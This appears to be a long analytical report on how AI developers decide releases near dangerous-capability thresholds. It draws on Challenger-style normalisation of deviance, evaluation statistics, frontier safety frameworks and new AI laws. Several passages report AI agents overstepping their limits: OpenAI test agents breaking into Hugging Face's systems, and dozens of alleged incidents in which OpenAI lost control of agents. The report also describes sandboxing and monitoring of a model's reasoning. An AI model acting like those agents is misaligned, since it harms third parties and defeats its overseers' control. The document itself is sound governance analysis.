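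Suppose a team works 40 hours a week, 32 of them on production and 8 on maintenance, which is just enough to keep its equipment in good order. Under pressure, it moves 6 hours from maintenance to production, and its productivity then falls by 3% a month:

| Time since the change | Productivity | Weekly output |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 100% | 32.0 |
| At once | 100% | 38.0 |
| 3 months | 91% | 34.7 |
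| 6 months | 83% | 31.7 |
| 12 months | 69% | 26.4 |

For more than five months the team does better than before, and a manager judged on the next quarter's results would call the change a success. After a year the team needs about 46 hours of production a week just to match its old output, so it cannot easily spare time for the maintenance that would help.

Managers in this position tend to overestimate how much harder pressure makes people work. In one of Repenning and Sterman's examples, a manager who needs six more hours of work per person demands more effort. Workers find two hours by cutting breaks and quietly take the other four from training and improvement. The manager sees six extra hours and concludes that the staff had been slacking, overestimating the effect of the pressure on effort by a factor of three. Workers have little reason to correct the mistake. At one company, engineers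 called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because everyone hid known defects and hoped someone else's would be discovered first.

The companies also promoted people who rescued troubled projects, while people who had prevented trouble had no visible result to point to. The article takes its title from a remark by an engineer at a car company.

Repenning and Sterman studied productivity and product quality. *The Capability Trap*, a later paper, suggests that the same loop also contributed to the fatal collapse of a road bridge in Minneapolis. It could affect AI developers too. A team that postpones building better tests to finish testing the current model on time will start on the next model with its old tools, and if releases overlap, that model may already be ready for testing. This is only an analogy, because nobody has published figures on how AI safety teams divide their time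 between testing today's model and preparing for the next.

### Who has to prove what

On the night before the Challenger launch, Robert Lund of Thiokol had to show that the motor was not ready, when normally he had to show that it was.

The burden of proof can shift without anyone deciding to shift it, and NASA never adopted the change as a policy. The first time an organisation goes ahead with an unexplained defect, someone has to justify it as an exception. After several successes, people repeat the justification already on file, and an engineer who objects has to explain what is different this time. Lawrence Mulloy's complaint that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch makes sense only if launching with damaged seals had already become normal.

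The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is weak. Take the invented AI model again, with its limit of a 20% success rate on dangerous tasks. The developer could require testers to show that the true rate is below 20%, meaning that the whole 95% interval lies under the limit. Or it could release the model unless testers show that the rate is above 20%. With Wilson intervals, the possible results divide like this:

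| Runs | Successes that show the rate is below 20% | Successes that leave it undecided | Successes that show it is above 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 to 4 | 5 to 15 | 16 or more |
| 200 | 0 to 28 | 29 to 51 | 52 or more |
| 800 | 0 to 137 | 138 to 182 | 183 or more |

Every result in the undecided column leads to release under one rule and to a halt under the other. With 50 runs, the column covers success rates from 10% to 30%. A model that succeeded in 15 of 50 runs, well over the limit, would still be released if the objectors had to prove their case.

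Once the burden of proof has shifted to those who object to a release, people who want to launch benefit from testing less, because a short test is less likely to produce enough evidence to stop them.

A precautionary designation keeps the burden of proof on showing that a model is safe, but that burden can still shift later, when the developer decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

### Twenty-four successes

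Before Challenger's last flight, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. That record sounds reassuring, and we can calculate how reassuring it should have been.

If each flight has a probability $p$ of disaster, independently of the others, the chance of 24 successes in a row is $(1-p)^{24}$. The highest value of $p$ that the record does not exclude at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

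$$(1-p)^{24} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/24} \approx 0.117$$

A record of 24 flights without a disaster is compatible with any failure rate up to almost 12%, though the true rate was probably a good deal lower. (A common shortcut for estimating this limit is to divide 3 by the number of successes, which gives 12.5% here.) Lowering the limit to 1% would take 299 successes, and supporting management's figure of 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000.

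The record was also nearly useless for settling the disagreement between managers and engineers. A run of 24 successes was almost certain if the managers were right, but it still had a 79% chance of happening if the engineers were right that the risk was 1 in 100. The record therefore favoured the managers' figure by only 1.27 to 1, and someone who began undecided between the two should have ended up about 56% confident in the managers.

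A clean record rules out very large risks. If each flight had a 25% chance of disaster, 24 successes in a row would happen about once in 1,000 tries. But organisations that manage dangerous technology usually need to know whether a risk is 1% or 0.01%, and a few dozen successes are too few to distinguish the two.

The calculation also assumes that the next attempt resembles the earlier ones. Challenger's last launch took place in much colder weather than any earlier shuttle launch. AI releases fit this assumption even less, because each new model is usually more capable than the earlier ones. NASA also knew at once when it had lost a shuttle, but an AI developer may not find out for some time, or ever, that somebody used its model to do serious harm.

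### Near misses that count as successes

The shuttle's record before the Challenger disaster looked clean only if one ignored the damaged seals. If each of the seven flights with trouble at the joints between booster segments had, say, a one in ten chance of ending in disaster, the overall risk would be about 3% per flight. Near misses can reveal a risk long before the first accident if people treat them as warnings.

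In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested how people judge decisions that lead to near misses, which they define as events in which chance helped to avert a failure. In one study, students and NASA staff rated a hypothetical project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and much more highly than after a failure. Since the near miss and the failure differed mostly in luck, the participants were largely rewarding luck.

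The researchers then tested whether near misses change people's later decisions. Students managed a simulated rover day by day, for payoffs that depended on their decisions. They all saw the same failure data, including estimates of wheel damage. The near-miss group received just one extra paragraph, according to the online supplement to Dillon and Tinsley. Participants with near-miss information tended to choose the riskier option, apparently because the risk felt lower to them.

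The participants already had the statistics, so the extra paragraph changed how dangerous the situation felt more than it changed what they knew about it. The design therefore addresses the objection that, in ordinary life, a person who survives several close calls may have learned that the danger is smaller than it looked and can reasonably worry less.

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied hurricanes and oil drilling and found that a near miss can lead to complacency or to action. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, people who interpret the event as a disaster that did not happen tend to make riskier decisions, while those who see it as a disaster that almost happened are more likely to take precautions. The same event fits both descriptions,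 so whoever writes the incident report has some influence over the next decision.

The experiments isolate one mechanism well but leave out most of what matters in an organisation. The rover players had no customers waiting and no colleagues to overrule. The experiments show that individuals tend to misread near misses even without schedule pressure, and such pressure presumably gives them another reason to do so.

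### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Real deadlines are harder to study, because researchers need many similar decisions, some made under time pressure and some not. Drug approval comes close to providing these. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has collected fees from drug companies and, in return, has aimed to finish its reviews by set dates.

In the New England Journal of Medicine in 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn studied American drug approvals made under review deadlines. They found that approvals bunched in the weeks just before the deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label.

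The 95% intervals were very wide: 1.3 to 27.8 for withdrawals and 1.2 to 20.5 for warnings. Few drugs are withdrawn, so moving a handful from one group to the other can change the result a lot. FDA staff replied that the data contained errors and that correct data did not support the conclusion. Carpenter and his colleagues revised their data and maintained that the link remained.

Even an undisputed link would have two possible explanations. Reviewers may have rushed decisions that needed more time, or the drugs with the most worrying evidence may have taken longest to review and so reached the deadline more often, without the deadline making any decision worse. Probably some of both happened. The study is suggestive evidence that deadlines can affect safety, and unlike the shuttle investigations, it includes a comparison with similar decisions made under less pressure. No comparable study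 of AI releases exists, and it would be hard to do one with so few releases and so little public information about their deadlines.

### Four mechanisms in AI laboratories

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that the leading AI companies are already subject to the process Vaughan described. It names four mechanisms. Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle and shifts the burden of proof onto people who urge caution. False assurance sets in when people treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. Structural secrecy keeps safety information from those who could act on it. Independent oversight erodes as regulators cooperate too closely with the companies they regulate.

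The Challenger disaster illustrates production pressure and false assurance, while the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania illustrates structural secrecy. Operators at the plant had got used to handling small faults informally. When a valve stuck open, the instrument readings were confusing, and the operators acted on a mistaken idea of what was happening in the reactor.

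The third disaster is the pair of Boeing 737 MAX crashes in October 2018 and March 2019. Airbus had announced a more efficient version of a rival airliner, and Boeing chose to modify the 737 because that was quicker and cheaper than designing a new aircraft. Keeping the MAX a 737 variant also spared airlines expensive simulator training for their pilots. The larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically.

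MCAS was originally meant to act only in rare situations when the nose pointed steeply upward. During development Boeing gave it more power over the aircraft and let it rely on a single sensor. Each change was assessed and judged acceptable. In both crashes a faulty sensor reading made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not overcome it.

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, was supposed to check the design, but Boeing employees acting on its behalf did much of the safety analysis. A congressional investigation found that FAA managers had overruled concerns raised by the agency's own engineers. Barkett and colleagues see the same weakness in AI, where companies write their own safety policies, run most of the tests and decide whether the results are good enough.

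The comparison between self-certification at Boeing and in AI is persuasive, but the 737 MAX is a less convincing example of normalised deviance. Boeing made the crucial changes while designing the aircraft, before it had a record of safe flights to reassure anyone. Barkett and colleagues also say that Boeing's engineers knew the risks and that commercial pressure overrode their concerns, which sounds closer to the explanation Vaughan argued against, in which managers calculate the risks and accept them.

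Their evidence about AI companies is thinner than their evidence about the disasters:

| Mechanism | What Barkett and colleagues cite in AI | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Competition between companies and between the US and China | Decisions that the pressure changed |
| False assurance | Companies treat good test scores and uneventful releases as proof of safety | Records of a release approved for that reason |
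| Structural secrecy | Safety researchers who resigned and criticised their employers | The views of those who stayed |
| Eroding oversight | Companies set and enforce their own rules | An earlier period of stronger oversight |

The claim that the burden of proof has already shifted at AI companies rests on four works: the 2013 race model by Armstrong and colleagues (in a later printing), a 2014 book, a 2018 paper on the rhetoric of an AI race, and a 2025 paper on cooperation between companies. The first three are too old to document how today's companies make release decisions. The claim may be true, but it needs evidence from inside the companies, such as minutes of release meetings.

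The last row of the table also shows a difficulty with the concept of normalisation of deviance, which requires an existing norm. NASA's engineers had a written requirement that the seals should not erode, whereas many AI safety rules are only a few years old and still changing. Barkett and colleagues recognise this and consider it worse, since a risky practice can become the standard without ever counting as a departure. They may be right, but then it is hard to say what observation would show that a company had *not* normalised anything.

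### The organisations that did not fail

Barkett and colleagues chose disasters with unusually full records to show how the mechanisms work. They say that these cases do not establish how often such mechanisms end in failure.

Without a comparison group, it is also impossible to say how well the mechanisms predict disaster. Suppose that 5% of organisations handling a dangerous technology will have a disaster, and that 90% of those show all four mechanisms. Finding all four in a company would raise its estimated chance of disaster from 5% to 19% if 20% of safe organisations also show them, but only to 5.6% if 80% do. The 80% figure is quite plausible, because almost every large company has competitors, past successes and separate departments.

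Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found normalisation of deviance in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. The process is therefore probably common, so every organisation has reason to take precautions, but its presence would be a poor predictor of which organisations will fail.

AI developers have also sometimes accepted costly delays, as Anthropic did with Mythos and OpenAI did with some of its training in August 2026. These delays count against any claim that developers always give in to commercial pressure. They count less against Vaughan's account, in which NASA also stopped for clear threats but flew with ambiguous ones. OpenAI paused after its agents had broken into another company's systems, which was a very clear warning. A costly delay over an ambiguous test result would be stronger evidence that a company had resisted the drift toward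 smaller margins.

### Seeing drift before the accident

Drift is much easier to recognise when the reader knows the outcome. Vaughan writes that the eroded seals and the falling foam looked like signals of danger only in retrospect. A historian of Challenger can pick out the memos about seals from thousands of documents about other parts, many of which must have contained worries that came to nothing.

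Barkett and colleagues accept much of this objection. They write that the full evidence for their theory appears only after the failure it predicts, and that resignations and revised safety policies would also be expected in organisations that were learning under difficult conditions. They propose a partial test that researchers could run without waiting for a disaster, by collecting every revision of the companies' safety policies and recording what came just before each one. If the companies are learning, the changes should follow new safety findings, whereas if they are normalising, the rules should loosen after competitive events such as a rival's release.

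AI companies have both loosened and strengthened their safety measures. Anthropic cited competitors when it dropped its commitment to pause, and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after the attack on Hugging Face. Two cases are too few to support a conclusion. Anyone doing a full count would first have to define what makes a rule looser, since companies often describe loosening a rule as clarifying it.

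Even a clear pattern of loosening after competitive events would not necessarily confirm Vaughan's theory. Anthropic announced its change and argued for it publicly. Its leaders still saw the risk but had decided that pausing on their own would not reduce it, as the race models predict. Better information about warning signs would help an organisation that no longer sees its margin shrinking, but one that knowingly shrinks its margin because of its rivals would need some assurance about what those rivals will do.

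## What do developers' own rules and the law require near a threshold?

When a frontier model comes near a threshold, its developer decides whether to go ahead, under rules it wrote and can change. California now requires the largest developers to publish such rules and can fine them for breaking those rules. The exact wording therefore matters more than it did when the rules were voluntary, though much of it leaves the company free to decide either way.

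### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI still works from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. In August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting the document, most of which dates from 2023 and no longer fits the systems it builds (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In the 2025 version, OpenAI predicted that it would update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. However, it designated Astra Critical on 1 September, two weeks after announcing the rewrite and before completing it.

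Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, staff run automated tests on each new frontier model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from different parts of the company, reviews the report and can either decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for more research. If the model has crossed one, staff also write a Safeguards Report on the protections and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. It is supposed to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm, so it has to consider delays as well as safety.

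The group only makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership can reject them, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. In October 2025, when OpenAI restructured under agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the committee gained the power to halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own thresholds. Its chair at the time, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sat on the board of the nonprofit foundation that controls OpenAI but not on the board of the company.

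OpenAI's published rules let a release proceed unless the committee steps in, whereas a NASA waiver needs the technical authority's approval.

In November 2026, OpenAI described safety reviews between research, internal use and release. Each review covers the whole set of protections because their relative importance changes between stages. During training, when OpenAI knows least about whether the model will behave as intended, it relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring. Once employees or customers give the model wider access, the model's own behaviour and the limits built into the surrounding system matter more. OpenAI added that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which leaves open which reviews the group has to see.

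For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results in each area and its reasons for going ahead, though it may redact what it considers necessary. Employees can request a summary of the group's recommendation. Outside experts test a model if OpenAI thinks the release warrants it and suitable testers are available. Most outsiders therefore learn how close the decision was only after OpenAI has made it.

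### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive made the final decision jointly with the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who ensures that the company follows the policy. Before going ahead, they had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses some of the board's members.

Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models and the protections around them, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of planned safety work. Readers can learn more from a Risk Report than from a statement that a model passed, but it is harder to check an assessment of overall risk than a finding about whether one model crossed a threshold.

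Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. It runs "early warning" tests designed to raise an alert before a model reaches one. Under the 2025 version of its framework, staff then prepare a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An internal Google governance body must find the case adequate before the model's general release.

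At all three companies, the final decision rests with people who are also responsible for the company's commercial success, or with internal bodies. The Columbia board objected to a similar arrangement in the shuttle programme.

### When testers cannot rule a threshold out

When tests cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, the developer can treat it as having done so as a precaution. OpenAI did this when it "decided to treat" GPT-5's main reasoning model as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not list this as a separate outcome, but the Safety Advisory Group can reach it by judging the evidence as a whole.

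Proving that a model has crossed a threshold can be very hard. To prove that a model meets the Critical definition in cybersecurity, testers would have to watch it break into many well-defended real systems or realistic copies of them. To prove that a model enables novices to make a biological weapon, researchers would need long laboratory studies, and they could not ethically let anyone complete the last step. A developer that waited for proof would leave the model without extra protection in the meantime.

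The costs also favour acting on a doubt. Let $p$ be the probability that the model is past the threshold, $C$ the cost of the extra safeguards, and $L$ the expected harm from releasing a dangerous model without them. If the safeguards prevent that harm, they are worth having when

$$pL > C, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{C}{L}.$$

If the harm would be 50 times as great as the burden of the safeguards, a 2% chance of that harm is enough to justify them. A developer that insisted on 95% certainty before adding safeguards would be treating the harm as barely greater than the burden of preventing it.

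No developer has defined "cannot rule out" as a percentage, so one team might use the phrase for a 2% chance and another for a 20% chance.

If OpenAI cannot rule out that a model has reached the High level, the same requirements apply as for a confirmed finding. At the Critical level, the same uncertainty has led to some restrictions but not a halt to all development. When OpenAI announced in August that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, it tightened the isolation of its test environments, began monitoring Astra's written reasoning whenever the model worked as an agent, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new standard. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model.

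A drawback of the designation is that a developer that has accepted it has less reason to keep measuring the model's capabilities, even though "at least High" covers everything from slightly above High to slightly below Critical. Treating a model as High is also less burdensome than treating it as Critical. Once a company has built safeguards for High models, it can reuse them, and OpenAI expects that most releases will need few new ones. Safeguards for Critical also apply during development and can delay research. Developers are therefore likely to be most tempted to decide that they can rule out a threshold when that threshold is Critical.

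### How safe is safe enough?

Once a model counts as past a threshold, the developer has to decide whether its safeguards are good enough. The main rules put the standard like this:

| Rules | Condition for release | Who judges whether the model meets it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025) | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | OpenAI's leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
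| Anthropic (2025) | Abilities "sufficiently far away" from the threshold, or the required safeguards in place | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | An adequate safety case | An internal governance body |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Acceptable systemic risk | The developer, which explains its reasoning to the EU's AI Office |

None of these conditions contains a number. One team might think a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing an attack that kills 5,000 people, while another team puts the chance at 1 in a million. The expected deaths are 5 a year by the first estimate and 0.005 by the second, and either team could call the risk sufficiently minimised.

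Developers' own rules set no fixed number, and a developer's leadership decides for itself what "sufficiently" means in them. British safety law has no fixed number either, but a court can disagree with the operator's judgment.

Nobody can yet calculate the probability of a catastrophe caused by an AI model well enough to compare it with a limit, so there are good reasons not to invent a number. The efficacy levels that OpenAI sets for individual safeguards are more practical numbers, and publishing them would let outsiders see the safeguard margin. The standard is also still changing. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues, though it called full safety cases "an aspirational north star".

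### If a rival is less careful

OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm this rigorously. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

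The argument for this provision is that if attackers can already get help from a rival's unprotected model, strict safeguards at OpenAI inconvenience customers without protecting anyone. The strength of this argument depends on whether the same attackers can get past both companies' safeguards.

Suppose that 20% of determined attackers can get dangerous help from the rival's model and 5% can get it from OpenAI's. OpenAI then loosens its safeguards until 15% succeed, which is still stricter than the rival. If everyone who can fool OpenAI's model can also fool the rival's, the total stays at 20% and the loosening does no harm. If success with one model is independent of success with the other, the share who get help from at least one rises from

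$$1 - 0.80 \times 0.95 = 24\% \quad\text{to}\quad 1 - 0.80 \times 0.85 = 32\%.$$

OpenAI would then have to decide whether eight points is a "meaningful" increase and estimate the overlap between two groups of attackers, most of whom it has never seen.

The requirement to stay more protective than the rival is meant to avoid a race to the bottom, and it does limit one. Two companies with the same provision could not keep undercutting each other, because each would have to remain stricter than the other. But both could lower their protections towards those of a careless third company, so the least careful developer of a comparable model determines how far everyone's protections can fall.

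In its ordinary judgements about whether safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. The framework does not require OpenAI to acknowledge this publicly. A rival's release could therefore make OpenAI's safeguards look more adequate without anyone invoking the formal provision.

In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind described some protections as recommendations to the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

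Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry. This could happen without any single company making a large change. It is a form of normalisation of deviance in which companies come to accept lower standards because a rival's release, rather than their own, passed without incident.

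### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if safety fell behind, whatever anyone else did, but it has since given up that firmer rule. Under version 3.0 of its policy, it would delay development if it thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Besides Jared Kaplan's argument about competitors, Anthropic gave a practical reason. Its original policy assumed that tests would show fairly clearly when a model had crossed a threshold. But for many results, Anthropic could neither show that the danger was present nor convincingly rule it out, so a pause that depended on a clear finding would work badly.

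Chris Painter of METR, who saw an early draft, told Time that he welcomed the emphasis on public risk reports. But he worried that without the tripwire, danger might increase gradually, without a single moment that sets off an alarm. NASA's managers came to accept badly eroded seals on the shuttle in small steps, which supports his concern.

The condition about leading the race also means that Anthropic would hold back when it has little to lose by doing so, but not in a close race, when restraint is most needed. The leader in the 2013 race model behaves the same way.

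One argument for the change is that an unconditional pledge is worth little if the company would break it under pressure, while an openly stated condition at least lets the public know what to expect. Anthropic can also still delay when its policy does not require it, as it did with a training run in November. But with its first policy, Anthropic tried to settle the question before anyone had a launch at stake, as airlines do with minimum equipment lists.

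### Twelve frameworks measured against other industries

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, compared the frameworks of twelve AI companies with risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Their 65 weighted criteria cover how a company identifies risks, analyses them and sets limits, reduces them, and organises oversight.

Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also worked out a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion:

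| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight and governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risk | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risk | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risk and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Comparing companies with the best practice among their peers is more informative than ranking them. The gap between typical practice and what some company already does is widest in governance, where improvement doesn't depend on unsolved science. Any company could appoint a risk officer or involve internal auditors next month. Yet the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, although Anthropic scored 75%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit. Even the imaginary company reaches only 39% on analysing risk, which suggests that part of the difficulty there is scientific.

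Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate, usually because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development. The researchers also found commitments that had become weaker in later versions without clear justification.

The percentages measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. The researchers used some subjective judgement to assess whether each commitment was present, but did not assess its quality. The criteria come from an earlier proposal, so a company that rejects the proposal could also reject the scores. The proposal's lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on the assessment. The assessment dates from December 2025, and Anthropic replaced the policy behind its 34%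 score two months later.

Vague promises are hard to break, so they give regulators little to enforce, even if a low score is not alarming in itself for a young industry. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks work better as a company's internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold it to account.

### What the law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to TensorFeed. Those developers must publish and follow a safety framework that also covers internal use of their models. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish information about their risk assessments. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally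 within 15 days.

California's act defines catastrophic risk much more broadly than OpenAI defines severe harm. The act covers a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's definition starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A developer whose own rules cover only harm on OpenAI's scale could still have to address smaller disasters under the act.

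SB 53 allows a developer to loosen its safety framework, but the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. This requirement addresses the unexplained changes that Stelling and colleagues found, although a desire to stay competitive would count as a justification.

Under the act, a company that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so the publicity of an enforcement case would probably hurt more than the fine. The act also gives developers a reason to make vague promises rather than precise ones, because a developer that has promised to act "as appropriate" can almost never be caught breaking that promise. Stelling and colleagues note that it is not yet clear what would count as a violation.

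OpenAI (2026) responded to the new laws in May by publishing the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that matches its practices to Californian and European requirements. It describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for these practices, including those that exceed legal requirements. OpenAI writes in the new document that its risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle". If this is the document that California enforces, a stricter promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework might be harder to enforce.

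New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and imposes similar duties, with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would also have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments negotiated with Governor Kathy Hochul removed that ban and brought the act close to California's.

Illinois has added a law on audits. Audits could provide the independent check that most of the twelve frameworks lacked, and an auditor with access to internal records could compare what a company promised with what it did. But an audit protects the safety margin only if the company has to wait for the auditor before releasing the model. Otherwise it is a review after the fact, which is useful for the next model.

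In the European Union, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, must evaluate their models, reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. They can show compliance by following the code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. The code requires a developer to set criteria for acceptable risk in advance and proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable. The developer makes that judgement itself but has to give its reasons to a regulator.

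### Can an authority stop a release?

The EU's AI Act provides the clearest legal power. Since August 2026, it has allowed the European Commission to require a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $60 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.8 billion, which is large enough to weigh against the cost of a late launch.

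Even so, the Commission does not license models before release. It would have to learn of a danger, investigate and then act, usually after the model was on sale. A recall also cannot retrieve every copy of a model whose weights have become public.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act contain no such power. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, instead relied on older, more general law when he sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. He alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance, which in law means conduct that interferes with rights the public shares. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that he wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

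California's suit against OpenAI concerns testing and development, which a rule about release would not cover. Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint also alleges OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but disclosed only 27 publicly. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

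The penalties are $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If a judge counted each of the 80 alleged incidents as one violation, the total would be about $400,000, but California courts can also count violations by the number of people misled, which could make the total far larger. The order to change practices would matter more, because a judge could in principle require OpenAI to meet certain conditions before it trains or tests a dangerous model, which would be stricter than anything in SB 53.

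But a court will rarely act quickly enough to decide whether a particular model is ready. Bonta filed the suit four months after the attack, and a contested case can take years, while OpenAI took 25 days to go from "cannot rule out" to declaring Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. A court can still punish a bad decision or change the rules for later ones.

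## How well can anyone tell which side of a threshold a model is on?

Developers' rules take effect when a model reaches a threshold, so they work only if someone can tell that it has. The tests for this can go wrong in several ways, and running them more often corrects only some of the errors.

### Thresholds in words, tests in numbers

When OpenAI judges whether a model could help novices make a biological weapon, it starts from the hypothesis that novices mainly lack laboratory skill, especially the know-how that scientists gain through practice. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the model's safety tests, describes four sets of questions about laboratory work, mostly about experiments that have gone wrong. For three of the sets, the indicative threshold is roughly the score that one in five experts would beat.

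But a model may solve a problem that a virologist has described precisely, and still fail a beginner who cannot say what went wrong.

For the Critical level, OpenAI wants to know whether a model could help an expert develop a new kind of threat. It uses four proxy tests in which the model predicts the results of laboratory experiments, including one on viruses that infect only bacteria. OpenAI writes that indicative thresholds for the three newest tests are difficult to set, and it based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored below all four thresholds, but surveying different experts might have led to different thresholds.

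In cybersecurity, which side of a threshold a model appears to be on depends heavily on which targets count as "hardened". Irregular, a company that tested Astra for OpenAI, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, while OpenAI's experts saw Astra break into a hardened browser and operating system. The targets and tools differed, so the findings can both be correct, but a developer with only Irregular's results would have had a weaker case for calling the model Critical.

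Even a numerical threshold can leave it unclear which side a model is on. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in the company's pace of development. In November, METR estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by about 1.9 times, and potentially by up to 3, so the true figure could be on either side of 2. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that after this estimate Anthropic could not confidently place its newest model, Mythos 5.2, below the threshold. METR's figure referred to another internal model, but he considers the two close in ability.

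### Three successes in 25

Suppose the invented model from earlier, with its limit of 20%, succeeds in 3 of 25 runs. Its success rate is again 12%, but the 95% interval is now about 3% to 31%. A model with a true rate of 22%, above the limit, would succeed three or fewer times in about one in six such tests.

The interval here comes from the exact binomial method, which is cautious. The simple formula with the standard error would give −0.7% to 24.7%. The negative end is obviously wrong, but the upper end is the more dangerous mistake, because it makes the model look safer than the data allow. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared methods on 80,000 simulated data sets, some with only three results. Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained the true rate about as often as they should even in the small sets, and the simple ones did not. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which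 justifies the simple formula when there are plenty of data.)

Real safety tests are often this small. The UK's AI Security Institute gave GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 95.0% ± 9.8% on expert-level hacking tasks, a range that extends to 104.8%. The table shows some other results from OpenAI's system cards, with Wilson intervals calculated from the counts:

| Test | Model | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
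| Breaking through software like that in OpenAI's internal systems | GPT-6 Astra | 10 of 22 | 27% to 65% |
| Finding bugs in OpenAI's research experiments | GPT-6 Astra | 32 of 41 | 63% to 88% |
| Simulated 32-step attack on a company network | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 of 10 | 40% to 89% |
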